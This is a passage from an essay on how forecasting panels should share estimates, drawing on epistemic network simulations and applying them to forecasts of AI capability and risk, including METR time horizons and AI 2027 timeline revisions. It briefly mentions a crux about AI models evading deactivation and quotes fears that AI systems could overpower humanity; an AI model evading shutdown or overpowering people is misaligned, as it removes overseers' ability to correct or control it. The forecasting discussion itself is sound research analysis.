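Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner but were wrong more often than groups with fewer links, such as a ring in which each doctor hears from only two neighbours. To see why, suppose the new drug is better, and ten doctors all start between 50% and 60% confident in it. Together they treat 10,000 patients. About 12% of the time, 4,950 or fewer will recover. If all ten doctors see the full results, this multiplies their odds by 0.67 or less, which takes even a doctor who started just below 60% to under 50%, so they all give up on the drug at once. In a ring,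 each doctor sees the results for only 3,000 patients. A doctor near 60% would give up only if 1,450 or fewer of those recovered, which happens about 3% of the time and is unlikely to happen around the whole ring in the same round.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Having fewer links helped only when the problem was hard. With ten agents each running 1,000 tests per round, the benefit was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it had disappeared by 52.5%. This makes sense because misleading results become much rarer as the success rate rises. The chance that fewer than half of 10,000 patients recover is 42% at a success rate of 50.1%, but less than one in a million at 52.5%.

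The benefit also shrank in large groups, while the delay grew. With 100 agents and the better option at 50.1%, the ring always found the right answer but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds. If each round were a quarterly panel meeting, the ring would take about 494 years and the fully connected group would take five.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring network less accurate, but they doubt that hiding results is a good remedy even for hard problems, where data are scarcest. They prefer that agents keep investigating both options, or that the group require more evidence before dropping one. They also report that Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman found full communication better when agents often tried the less promising option on their own.

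Forecasting a rare catastrophe looks like a hard problem in this sense, because data are scarce and each new report can be misleading. That is a reason to take lock-in seriously, though nobody knows which settings of the model, if any, match a real panel. A and B certainly shouldn't hide reports from each other to prevent lock-in.

### Separating what people believe from what they test

The agents in Zollman's model share results but not opinions, so they never conciliate. In 2025, Justin and colleagues added a step in which agents compare their estimates and respond to disagreement. The researchers could then vary how agents respond to peers independently of how agents choose what to test.

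The agents choose between two options that succeed at rates of 0.501 and 0.500, but they know neither rate. Groups have 3 to 12 members, who all see one another's results. Each agent starts with an opinion about each option, equivalent to having seen 1 to 250 successes and 1 to 250 failures. In every round, each agent tests one option 1,000 times. A simulation lasts 10,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. A group counted as successful only if all its members were testing the better option at the end.

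Steadfast agents ignore one another's estimates, while conciliatory agents replace their own estimate of each option with the group's average. Justin and colleagues also tried Steglich-Petersen's proposal, in which agents keep their estimates but hold them less firmly the more they disagree with one another.

How much this mattered depended on how the agents chose what to test:

| Rule for choosing what to test | How the groups compared |
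|---|---|
| Always test the option that currently looks better | Steadfast groups succeeded significantly more often |
| The same, but with an exploration rate of 0.5% | Steadfast and conciliatory groups did equally well |
| Switch only after the other option has looked better for 10 rounds | Both did better than under the first rule, with steadfast groups still ahead |
| Switch only after 50 rounds (groups of 10) | Steadfast groups succeeded 95.7% of the time, conciliatory groups 93.1% |

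The *exploration rate* is the chance that an agent tests the option it thinks is worse. Justin and colleagues call the reluctance to switch *inertia*.

Conciliatory agents did badly under the first rule because, after averaging, they always agreed about which option was better, so they all tested the same one. If early results happened to favour the worse option, nobody collected the evidence that could have corrected the mistake. Agents who merely held their opinions less firmly had the same problem, because they reacted so strongly to the shared results that they soon held similar opinions anyway.

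Steadfast agents kept disagreeing even though they saw identical results, because the options were so close that starting opinions still affected which one looked better. For example, an agent might start with the equivalent of 250 successes and 100 failures for one option. After 50,000 shared tests in which exactly half succeed, the agent still rates the option at 50.15%. The starting opinion now makes up less than 1% of the agent's evidence, yet it shifts the estimate by more than the 0.1-point difference that the group is trying to detect. These remaining differences of opinion kept some agents testing each option. The starting opinions were random in the simulation, so they were useful only because they differed.

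A little exploration had the same effect without anyone holding on to an opinion. In a group of ten with an exploration rate of 0.5%, someone tests the unpopular option about once every 20 rounds, or about 500,000 times over the whole simulation. That is enough to estimate a success rate to within about 0.07 percentage points, so the tests would usually, but not always, reveal a difference of 0.1 points. Most groups with this exploration rate sometimes failed.

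Long inertia narrowed the gap but didn't quite close it: conciliatory groups succeeded 93.1% of the time and steadfast groups 95.7%. The margins of error overlap slightly, but the difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. Conciliatory groups still failed 1.6 times as often (6.9% versus 4.3%). Justin and colleagues report that even longer inertia made the difference smaller.

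In the bandit model, when agents simply tested the option that looked best, conciliatory groups agreed faster than steadfast ones but were less accurate. Douven found the reverse. Douven's conciliatory agents were slow because they gave little weight to new evidence, but that evidence kept reaching all of them, and averaging cancelled some of its errors. Agents in the bandit model have already shared all their results before they average, so averaging has no separate errors to cancel and only removes the differences that kept both options under test.

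*Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) fits this explanation. Assaad simulated groups of ten agents for 100 rounds. Each agent received a piece of evidence every round whatever it believed, so averaging opinions couldn't stop the evidence from coming in. When the agents interpreted the evidence correctly, those who shared it directly were the most accurate, followed by those who averaged their opinions, and both groups did better than agents who didn't communicate. Agents who could report only "true" or "false" generally did worse than if they hadn't communicated.

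The 2025 simulations show that conciliation can stop a group from learning, but not how often it does. Justin and colleagues kept the two options' success rates at 0.501 and 0.500 throughout, well inside the range where Rosenstock and colleagues found that communication could do harm. If one option had been better by two or three percentage points, conciliatory groups would probably have found it nearly as reliably as steadfast ones.

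They do support keeping belief and investigation separate. If A lowers her forecast to 11% but still investigates the safeguard, the panel gets the same evidence as if she had stayed at 20%.

This works only if A feels free to investigate something her colleagues think unpromising. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O’Connor (2023) studied agents who prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbours do. This preference generally made groups less likely to agree on the truth, and sometimes left them permanently divided in both belief and action. A panel whose members all want to work on the same thing can therefore miss evidence even if nobody has changed their forecast.

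### What people do when they see others' estimates

Experiments show that seeing other people's estimates can make individuals more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an experiment in which groups of six played estimation games over three rounds. When they judged a proportion, the median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. Almost all the improvement came from the first exchange, so a panel may not need to keep repeating the exercise to get this benefit.

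Individual estimates can improve without improving the group estimate. If A, B and C forecast 20%, 2% and 8% and all move to their average of 10%, most of them may end up closer to the best forecast, but the average hasn't changed. Anyone who sees only the revised forecasts will find three people who agree on 10%, and can't tell that the highest forecast was originally ten times the lowest.

That appearance of agreement is especially misleading if most of the group started out wrong in the same direction. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people who see others' answers tend to move toward the common ones, so the estimates bunch more tightly around the biased value. The paper proposes drawing on people who resist this influence. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* reports that earlier work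 improved collective accuracy by selecting such people's predictions. Some of them presumably hold firm because they know something, and others because they are stubborn. A panel could start to tell these apart by checking their past forecasts, but only if it had recorded each person's forecast before and after they saw the others.

When people share estimates, their confidence spreads too. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 people another person's answer to each of 15 factual questions, along with that person's confidence, and let them revise their own answers. The researchers used the revisions to build a simple model of influence in which repeated exchanges could lead a group to converge or split. The paper on financial predictions also cites evidence that seeing other people's confidence can lead people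 to change their predictions for the worse. Nobody can check whether confidence goes with accuracy in a forecast about 2100, so A and B would do better to exchange their reasons first.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether social influence helps or harms a crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They concluded that the effect depends jointly on how far influence is concentrated in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed.

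Suppose five forecasters say 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%, which average 10%. Forecasts of rare catastrophes often look like this, with most people low and a few much higher. Now suppose the whole panel adopts the forecast of one influential member. If the best forecast would be 3%, following any of the four lowest members would bring the panel closer to it than averaging would. If the best forecast would be 10%, following any member would take the panel further from it. Without knowing the best forecast, the panel can't tell whether following that member is better than averaging.

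Rewards can add to the problem, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports. Someone paid only for their own accuracy has good reason to copy the crowd when it is usually right, but copying adds nothing to what the crowd knows. A panel could avoid this by rewarding members for the forecasts they make before seeing anyone else's.

### Recording two forecasts

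The simplest safeguard is for each member to write down an independent impression before the discussion and give an all-things-considered forecast afterwards. The panel publishes both but pools only the impressions. Member A might publish 20% as her impression and 11% as the forecast she would act on.

Pooling all-things-considered forecasts counts some opinions more than once. Suppose C's own reasoning leads to 8%, but C has talked to A and given her opinion equal weight, and so tells the panel 14%:

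| Forecaster | Independent impression | Forecast given to the panel | Share of the panel's average that comes from their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 1/2 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 1/3 |
| C | 8% | 14% | 1/6 |
| Average | 10% | 12% | |

A's reasoning gets half the weight, not the third the panel thinks it has given her, because it counts once in her own forecast and again through C's. If C had talked to B instead, C would have said 5% and the average would have been 9%, so the result depends on who happened to talk to whom. Two of the three forecasters also appear to have independently put the risk above 10%, when only A did.

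C did nothing wrong by listening to A, and 14% may be the right number for C to use when deciding whether to build a shelter. But it is a mistake for others to treat that number as an opinion separate from A's.

On a larger panel, double counting can change the decision. Suppose A's impression is 20% and nine others are at 2%. The average is 3.8%, below the 5% threshold for the shelter, so the panel doesn't build it. But if each of the nine has already given A's forecast a fifth of the weight, they all report 5.6%, the average rises to 7.0%, and the panel builds the shelter. A's reasoning now has 28% of the weight instead of 10%. It may deserve that much, for instance if the other nine rely on the same sources and their errors are correlated, but the panel should make that adjustment deliberately and explain why.

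People should still change their independent impressions when they learn something. If B shows A that A counted one safeguard's failure twice, A should lower her impression, because her own reasoning now leads to a lower number. If she lowers her number only because B is careful and said 2%, she should make that change in her all-things-considered forecast. The two cases aren't always easy to tell apart, since B's disagreement may prompt A to recheck her reasoning and find the error. Asking members to explain each change to their impression would help, and keeping the original figure lets others see how far the discussion has moved it.

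Nobody's impression is completely independent. A forecaster who has already read Ord's 10% estimate for AI can't know exactly what she would have said otherwise. Writing an impression down before the panel meets prevents the other members' opinions from influencing it, but not estimates that everyone read years earlier.

The panel can also use both numbers to learn whether its members listen to others too much or too little, by scoring the two sets of forecasts separately on questions that resolve within a year or two. If the all-things-considered forecasts do better, members have gained by listening, but if they do worse, members may have been deferring to the wrong people. The panel would also see who reasons well alone and who mainly follows others well, which addresses Ngo's complaint that ordinary track records favour people who defer.

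Pooling all-things-considered forecasts can still work when an organiser can check the pooled forecasts against many resolved questions. No such check is available for a catastrophe decades away, so it matters more to know whose reasoning went into the number.

### Assigning someone to test the minority view

Recording A's 20% forecast preserves her opinion but doesn't produce evidence about it. Getting that evidence requires investigating the safeguard, and the panel can decide whether an investigation is worthwhile without deciding that she is right.

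In the earlier panel, A forecasts 20%, the nine others forecast 2%, and the pooled forecast is 3.8%. Suppose a study would show whether the safeguard can fail in the way A fears, and the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that it can. Everyone will move to 20% if the study finds the weakness and to 2% if it doesn't. The expected forecast after the study is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%, the same as the current pooled forecast.

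1. Without the study, the panel doesn't build the shelter.
2. A shelter that is worth building only above 5% costs 5% of the loss it would prevent.
3. If the study finds the weakness, the panel builds. At a risk of 20%, the shelter saves an expected 20% of the loss and costs 5%, for a gain of 15%.
4. There is a 10% chance of this, so the study is worth 1.5% of the loss, or 30% of the price of the shelter.

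The panel should therefore be willing to spend up to 30% of the shelter's price on a study to test an idea it thinks is 90% likely to be wrong. This assumes that the study will show conclusively whether the idea is right, and that there will still be time to build afterwards. If the panel's forecast were 10%, and the study could move it only to 15% or 6%, the panel would build the shelter either way, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

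The same calculation applies to the 2023 collaboration's crux about AI models evading deactivation. If everyone had thought a positive finding as unlikely as the sceptics did, they might have seen little reason to run the test, although a positive result could have changed even the sceptics' forecasts considerably.

An expert who holds a minority view can test it herself or leave the testing to a colleague who disagrees. She knows the argument best but may be too attached to it, while the colleague would spot its weaknesses sooner but may give up on it too early. They could design the study together and agree beforehand which results would count for and against the view, as participants in an adversarial collaboration do.

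### What the practice costs

Private work before discussion takes time. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration spent 80 hours on it. If ten panel members each spent that long forming an impression, the panel would use 800 hours before discussion began, much of it reading the same reports.

Two numbers per person are also easier to misuse than one. A journalist who wants an alarming figure can quote A's 20% without mentioning that she would act on 11%. And if the panel pools only independent impressions, members have an incentive to exaggerate them. On the panel of ten, A could claim that her impression was 35%, which would raise the average from 3.8% to 5.3%, enough to get the shelter built. Using the median would stop this, but it would also ignore her 20%. Scoring impressions on short-range questions discourages exaggeration on those questions, but does little to prevent it in forecasts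 of the catastrophe.

Testing an unpopular view can be expensive or unethical. Justin and colleagues point out that experimental physicists may need enormous investments in equipment to pursue a second line of research, and that doctors may not be allowed to keep giving patients a drug they think is much worse. The numbers in their simulations also don't transfer to real panels. If a panel meets every quarter, an inertia of 50 rounds would mean sticking with an approach for more than 12 years after it began to look worse. With an exploration rate of 0.5%, the same panel, with ten members, would test the less popular view about once every five years, which may be too seldom to matter.

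The practice can also delay a conclusion that the evidence already supports. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps a scientific community diverse can do harm if it stops members from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Zollman found that either sparse communication or stubborn starting beliefs could help a group, but that his agents might never agree if both were present. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, found a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed when agents decided whether to trust or discount reports that might be unreliable.

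A protected minority may also win for the wrong reasons. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an earlier experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a committed minority of about 20% could overturn the names that groups of 20 to 30 people had settled on for images. No name was more correct than another, so persistence alone was enough. If the panel gives A two colleagues and a budget, it should judge their work by what they find about the safeguard, not by how many members they win over.

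The panel can limit these drawbacks by setting an end date when it assigns the work. For example, it could give A's team one year and agree that the team will disband and A will lower her independent impression if the safeguard passes a specified number of tests. It should also name the events that would reopen the question, such as an accident in which a similar safeguard failed.

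## Speed against accuracy in forecasts of AI capability and risk

If a panel gives A's team a year to test a safeguard, AI systems will keep improving during that year, so a forecast that was accurate when the panel wrote it can be out of date by the time somebody uses it.

In Douven's simulations, speed meant how soon a group settles near a fixed true value. For AI, speed also includes how closely a forecast follows a true value that keeps changing, and a group can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

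### When the truth moves

The bounded-confidence models described earlier all hold the true value fixed. The figures below are a calculation from Douven's rule, and nobody has simulated them here. Suppose the true value rises by d in every round, and each round's evidence describes the world just before the latest rise:

1. If the agents' average forecast starts a round L below the truth, the evidence closes a share 1 − α of the gap and leaves αL.
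2. The truth then rises by d, so the new gap is αL + d.
3. In the long run the gap stops changing, so L = αL + d.
4. Solving for L gives a lasting lag of d/(1 − α).

The lag is 2d at a social weight of 0.5 and 10d at 0.9. Adding peers doesn't reduce the lag, because they are all behind by the same amount on average.

An agent's total typical error is the square root of the squared lag plus the squared random error. With noise of 0.2 and a truth that rises by one percentage point per round (d = 0.01), the long-run figures are:

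| Agent | Lag | Typical random error | Total typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, α = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| With 24 peers, α = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Alone, α = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.103 |
| With 24 peers, α = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.101 |

When the truth was fixed, the slow group was about five times as accurate as the lone fast updater, but here, where the truth moves, it is less accurate. The two are equally accurate when the truth moves by about 0.67 percentage points per round. Listening to peers still improves accuracy at both social weights, so the reversal comes from reacting slowly to evidence, not from conciliation. A group of 25 that could choose its social weight would be most accurate at about 0.7, with a typical error of 0.049.

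Agents who know that the truth is rising can add the expected rise to their forecast each round. This removes the lag if they estimate the rise per round, d, correctly. Otherwise, their forecast has a lasting error equal to the error in d divided by 1 − α. With a social weight α of 0.9, an estimate of d that is off by one point leaves the forecast off by ten points. Forecasting a moving quantity well therefore depends mostly on estimating its rate of change and noticing when that rate changes.

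All of this applies to quantities that people measure repeatedly, such as the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, but not to the probability of a single event. If A knew that her forecast of the catastrophe would rise by a point every quarter, she should raise it now.

### METR's time horizon as a forecasting target

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, an independent body that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a given probability. METR pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each AI model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and the 80% horizon is the task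 length at which the curve crosses 80%. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person could do in two hours.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which moved the record most of the way from 1.5 hours to the year-end forecasts.

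Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean a doubling about every seven months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, which would have taken the record to about 6.4 hours by then. The panel's longer-range forecasts imply even slower growth. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, while doubling every four months from 1.5 hours would reach 8 hours in early 2027.

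The panel's starting figure was out of date, which may explain part of this apparent lag. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, dates the Mythos preview to April 7, two weeks before the survey opened, so the 1.5-hour record belonged to the best model METR had measured, not the best in existence. Panellists who knew about the preview could have allowed for this, but any who relied on the stated baseline started a full doubling behind.

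Something similar had happened a few months earlier. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model scored 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute's 2025 accuracy study had found the same bias.

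The benchmark was noisy, however. According to a comment appended to the institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems, of which the new model solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and when a question is about the best score, every new model is another chance for a lucky result. One such result is weak evidence of a lag, and misses in the same direction on several benchmarks over several years are much better evidence.

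METR's measurements have their own errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value behind a measured 3.1 hours could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress.

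Equal multiples of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Rising from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the quick early growth in a straight line could overestimate later growth even without overreacting to anything.

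METR also keeps changing its tasks as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated, and by May METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the assessment included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

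Forecasters predicting METR's next figure have to predict METR's choices as well as the models' abilities. Using that figure to estimate how much work AI can do raises a further problem, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI to argue that the length of task its models could complete inside the company, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, forecasters who were slow to follow the chart may have made smaller errors about AI at work than about the benchmark.

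### Dates that keep moving

In the same spring survey, the panel forecast when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, on a demanding definition that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Because these dates assume agreement before 2100, a forecaster who held both expert medians would give only a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050.

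The institute compared answers to one other question with the panel's answers from nine months earlier. Panellists had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. They may have been catching up with evidence or deferring to the experts, and the averages don't show which. It is also too early to know whether they moved too far, since the question is about 2040.

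The AI Futures Project publishes revisions far more often. It wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's authors, Lifland says that its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Kokotajlo has since moved later and then earlier again:

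| When | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| When writing began | Close to the scenario's dates |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier, with a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a stronger milestone, reached when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones.

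Some of this movement may come from a change in the question. Until August, the authors had not decided whether to forecast what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They then chose the second. An author who had been allowing for a slowdown would have had to move their forecast earlier without having learned anything new about AI.

The November revision followed a report on Anthropic, where METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They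 all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

The revision may have come too late and also gone too far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thought that people who made major updates should have made them earlier. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks before the report. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

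The measurement was also imprecise. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks showed a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A milestone 24 months away at the old pace would be about 13 months away at 1.9 times that pace, but the interval allows for 9 to 16 months. Counting from November 2026, the milestone could arrive between August 2027 and March 2028. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range.

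The project's records suggest that noise played a part. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the project put it at 70 to 90%. AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind in August, but by November it appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. Real progress could hardly have produced that change in three months, so at least one of the two estimates was probably well off.

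Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree much as A and B do, though they share a model and most of their evidence. For the original scenario, their model predicted an AI system slightly stronger than an Automated Coder in December 2028. Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for possible mistakes in the model, and in August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. He planned to make a smaller adjustment in future because the newer model was better tested. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's results, and was slightly more confident because three ways of calibrating it had produced similar dates.

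Kokotajlo compromised on one of his inputs. He estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and expected an Automated Coder at a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested about 3.6 months per doubling, but he used 5, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In this simple calculation, using 5 months instead of 3.6 moves the date from late 2027 to about May 2028. He conciliated on the input that his colleagues knew about, which kept the reason for the change visible. However, his agreement with Lifland on the final date is weaker evidence than it would be if neither had influenced the other.

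Forecast dates can also move later without anyone having overestimated progress. This matters for sites such as Metaculus, which continually updates the published median of its users' forecasts. If a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, her median date is about six and a half years away. After a year without the technology, the median is still six and a half years away, so the published date has moved a year later although her view is unchanged. If she instead thought it equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, her median would start ten years away and move half a year later for every year of waiting. A later median is evidence of slower progress than expected only if it has moved by more than waiting alone would produce.

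### A test for overreaction

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for overreaction that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast was, as critics' claims of overreaction usually do. For a forecast p of a yes-or-no event, the test compares *movement*, the sum of the squared changes in p, with *uncertainty*, p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known.

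For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any period. If her forecast goes from p to q, the movement is (q − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). The first minus the second simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster doesn't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average, so p − q has an expected value of zero, and so does the whole expression. Over many questions, people who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain will show more movement than they should.

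Suppose a forecaster gives a series of probabilities for some AI milestone: 10%, 30%, 15% and 35%. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04, or 0.1025. At 10%, her uncertainty was 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and she should have expected that much movement in total by the time the outcome was known. She has already exceeded that amount, and at 35% she should expect another 0.23.

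This is still poor evidence that she is irrational, because alarming news sometimes arrives and can move a rational person from 10% to 35%. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a single forecast starting at 10%, total movement would have to exceed 1.64, or about 41 swings of 20 percentage points, before anyone could reject rationality at the usual 95% level. The test is much more sensitive with many forecasts. They recommend using its ordinary version only when the combined movement is at least 3, which would take about 30 sequences like hers.

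The sequences also need to concern different events. If 30 forecasters all raised their estimates in November because of METR's report on Anthropic, their sequences would count as closer to one than to 30.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters of geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market had almost no excess movement once the researchers removed the fastest fluctuations. Random mistakes in reporting a forecast also increase movement, so some of the 20% may come from carelessness.

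People can overreact to news on average and still underreact to the most important news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found that people respond too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their predicted dates too much after minor benchmark results and too little when the pace of progress doubles.

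The test doesn't work for forecast dates such as Kokotajlo's. Dates have no fixed range like the 0 to 1 of probabilities, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that without one, any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster. The AI Futures Project could make its revisions easier to test by tracking the probability that an Automated Coder will exist by a fixed date, using the same definition throughout.

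The test also cannot establish that a single forecaster is updating too little. At 2%, B has uncertainty of 0.0196, so he should expect little total movement, and one change of 14 points would account for all of it. A, at 20%, should expect about eight times as much. A long run of small changes on one question could mean that B is stubborn or that he has received no important evidence.

### Small and frequent updates

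Evidence about accuracy is more useful to a forecaster in practice. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They measured each person's updating habits on half the questions and used those habits to predict the person's accuracy on the other half.

The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. The average change overall was 20 percentage points. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, a forecaster who was typical in other respects scored about 0.33 if their changes averaged 10 points and about 0.39 if they averaged 31. Updating more often than usual went with a similar improvement in score. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 for the main group, and changed them by 11 points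 at a time.

Shrinking every change would not necessarily make a forecaster more accurate. People who made small changes did better mainly because their first forecasts were good, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started no better than anyone else but became more accurate over time. When the researchers recalculated the final forecasts with every change enlarged by 20 to 30%, accuracy improved by 0.3%. This suggests that the typical forecaster's changes were about the right size and, if anything, a little too small.

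That result does not necessarily conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's finding of excess movement among forecasters of the same kind of question, because Atanasov and colleagues' simulation scored only the final forecast. Swings that cancel out add to movement but have little effect on that forecast.

There is some evidence that these habits can be taught. In Scientific American, the researchers report that they randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of forecasting training, and that this group then made smaller, more frequent revisions and more accurate forecasts. The training also covered base rates and ways of combining information, so the smaller revisions may have been more a sign of better reasoning than a cause of it.

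Half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and participants could see their scores. A forecaster of AI benchmarks works in similar conditions and could reasonably update often too, revising after each new measurement. Frequent updates are less useful to someone forecasting a catastrophe by 2100, because most weeks bring no relevant evidence and the forecaster gets no score to show whether the changes helped.

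### From capability to risk

Forecasters often revise their capability and risk estimates on the same day. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said after METR's report that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR expected that AI systems emerging from a feedback loop in AI research could quickly develop new weapons and overpower humanity. Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear such outcomes think they are a few years away, and that others dispute many of the premises.

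METR's estimate bears on how soon powerful systems may arrive. It contains much less evidence about what those systems would try to do, or whether anyone could stop them. A and B can separate the two. Suppose new evidence persuades both that the dangerous technology in the earlier example is 80% likely to arrive:

| | Arrival | Catastrophe if it arrives | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
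| A | 50%, then 80% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| B | 20%, then 80% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

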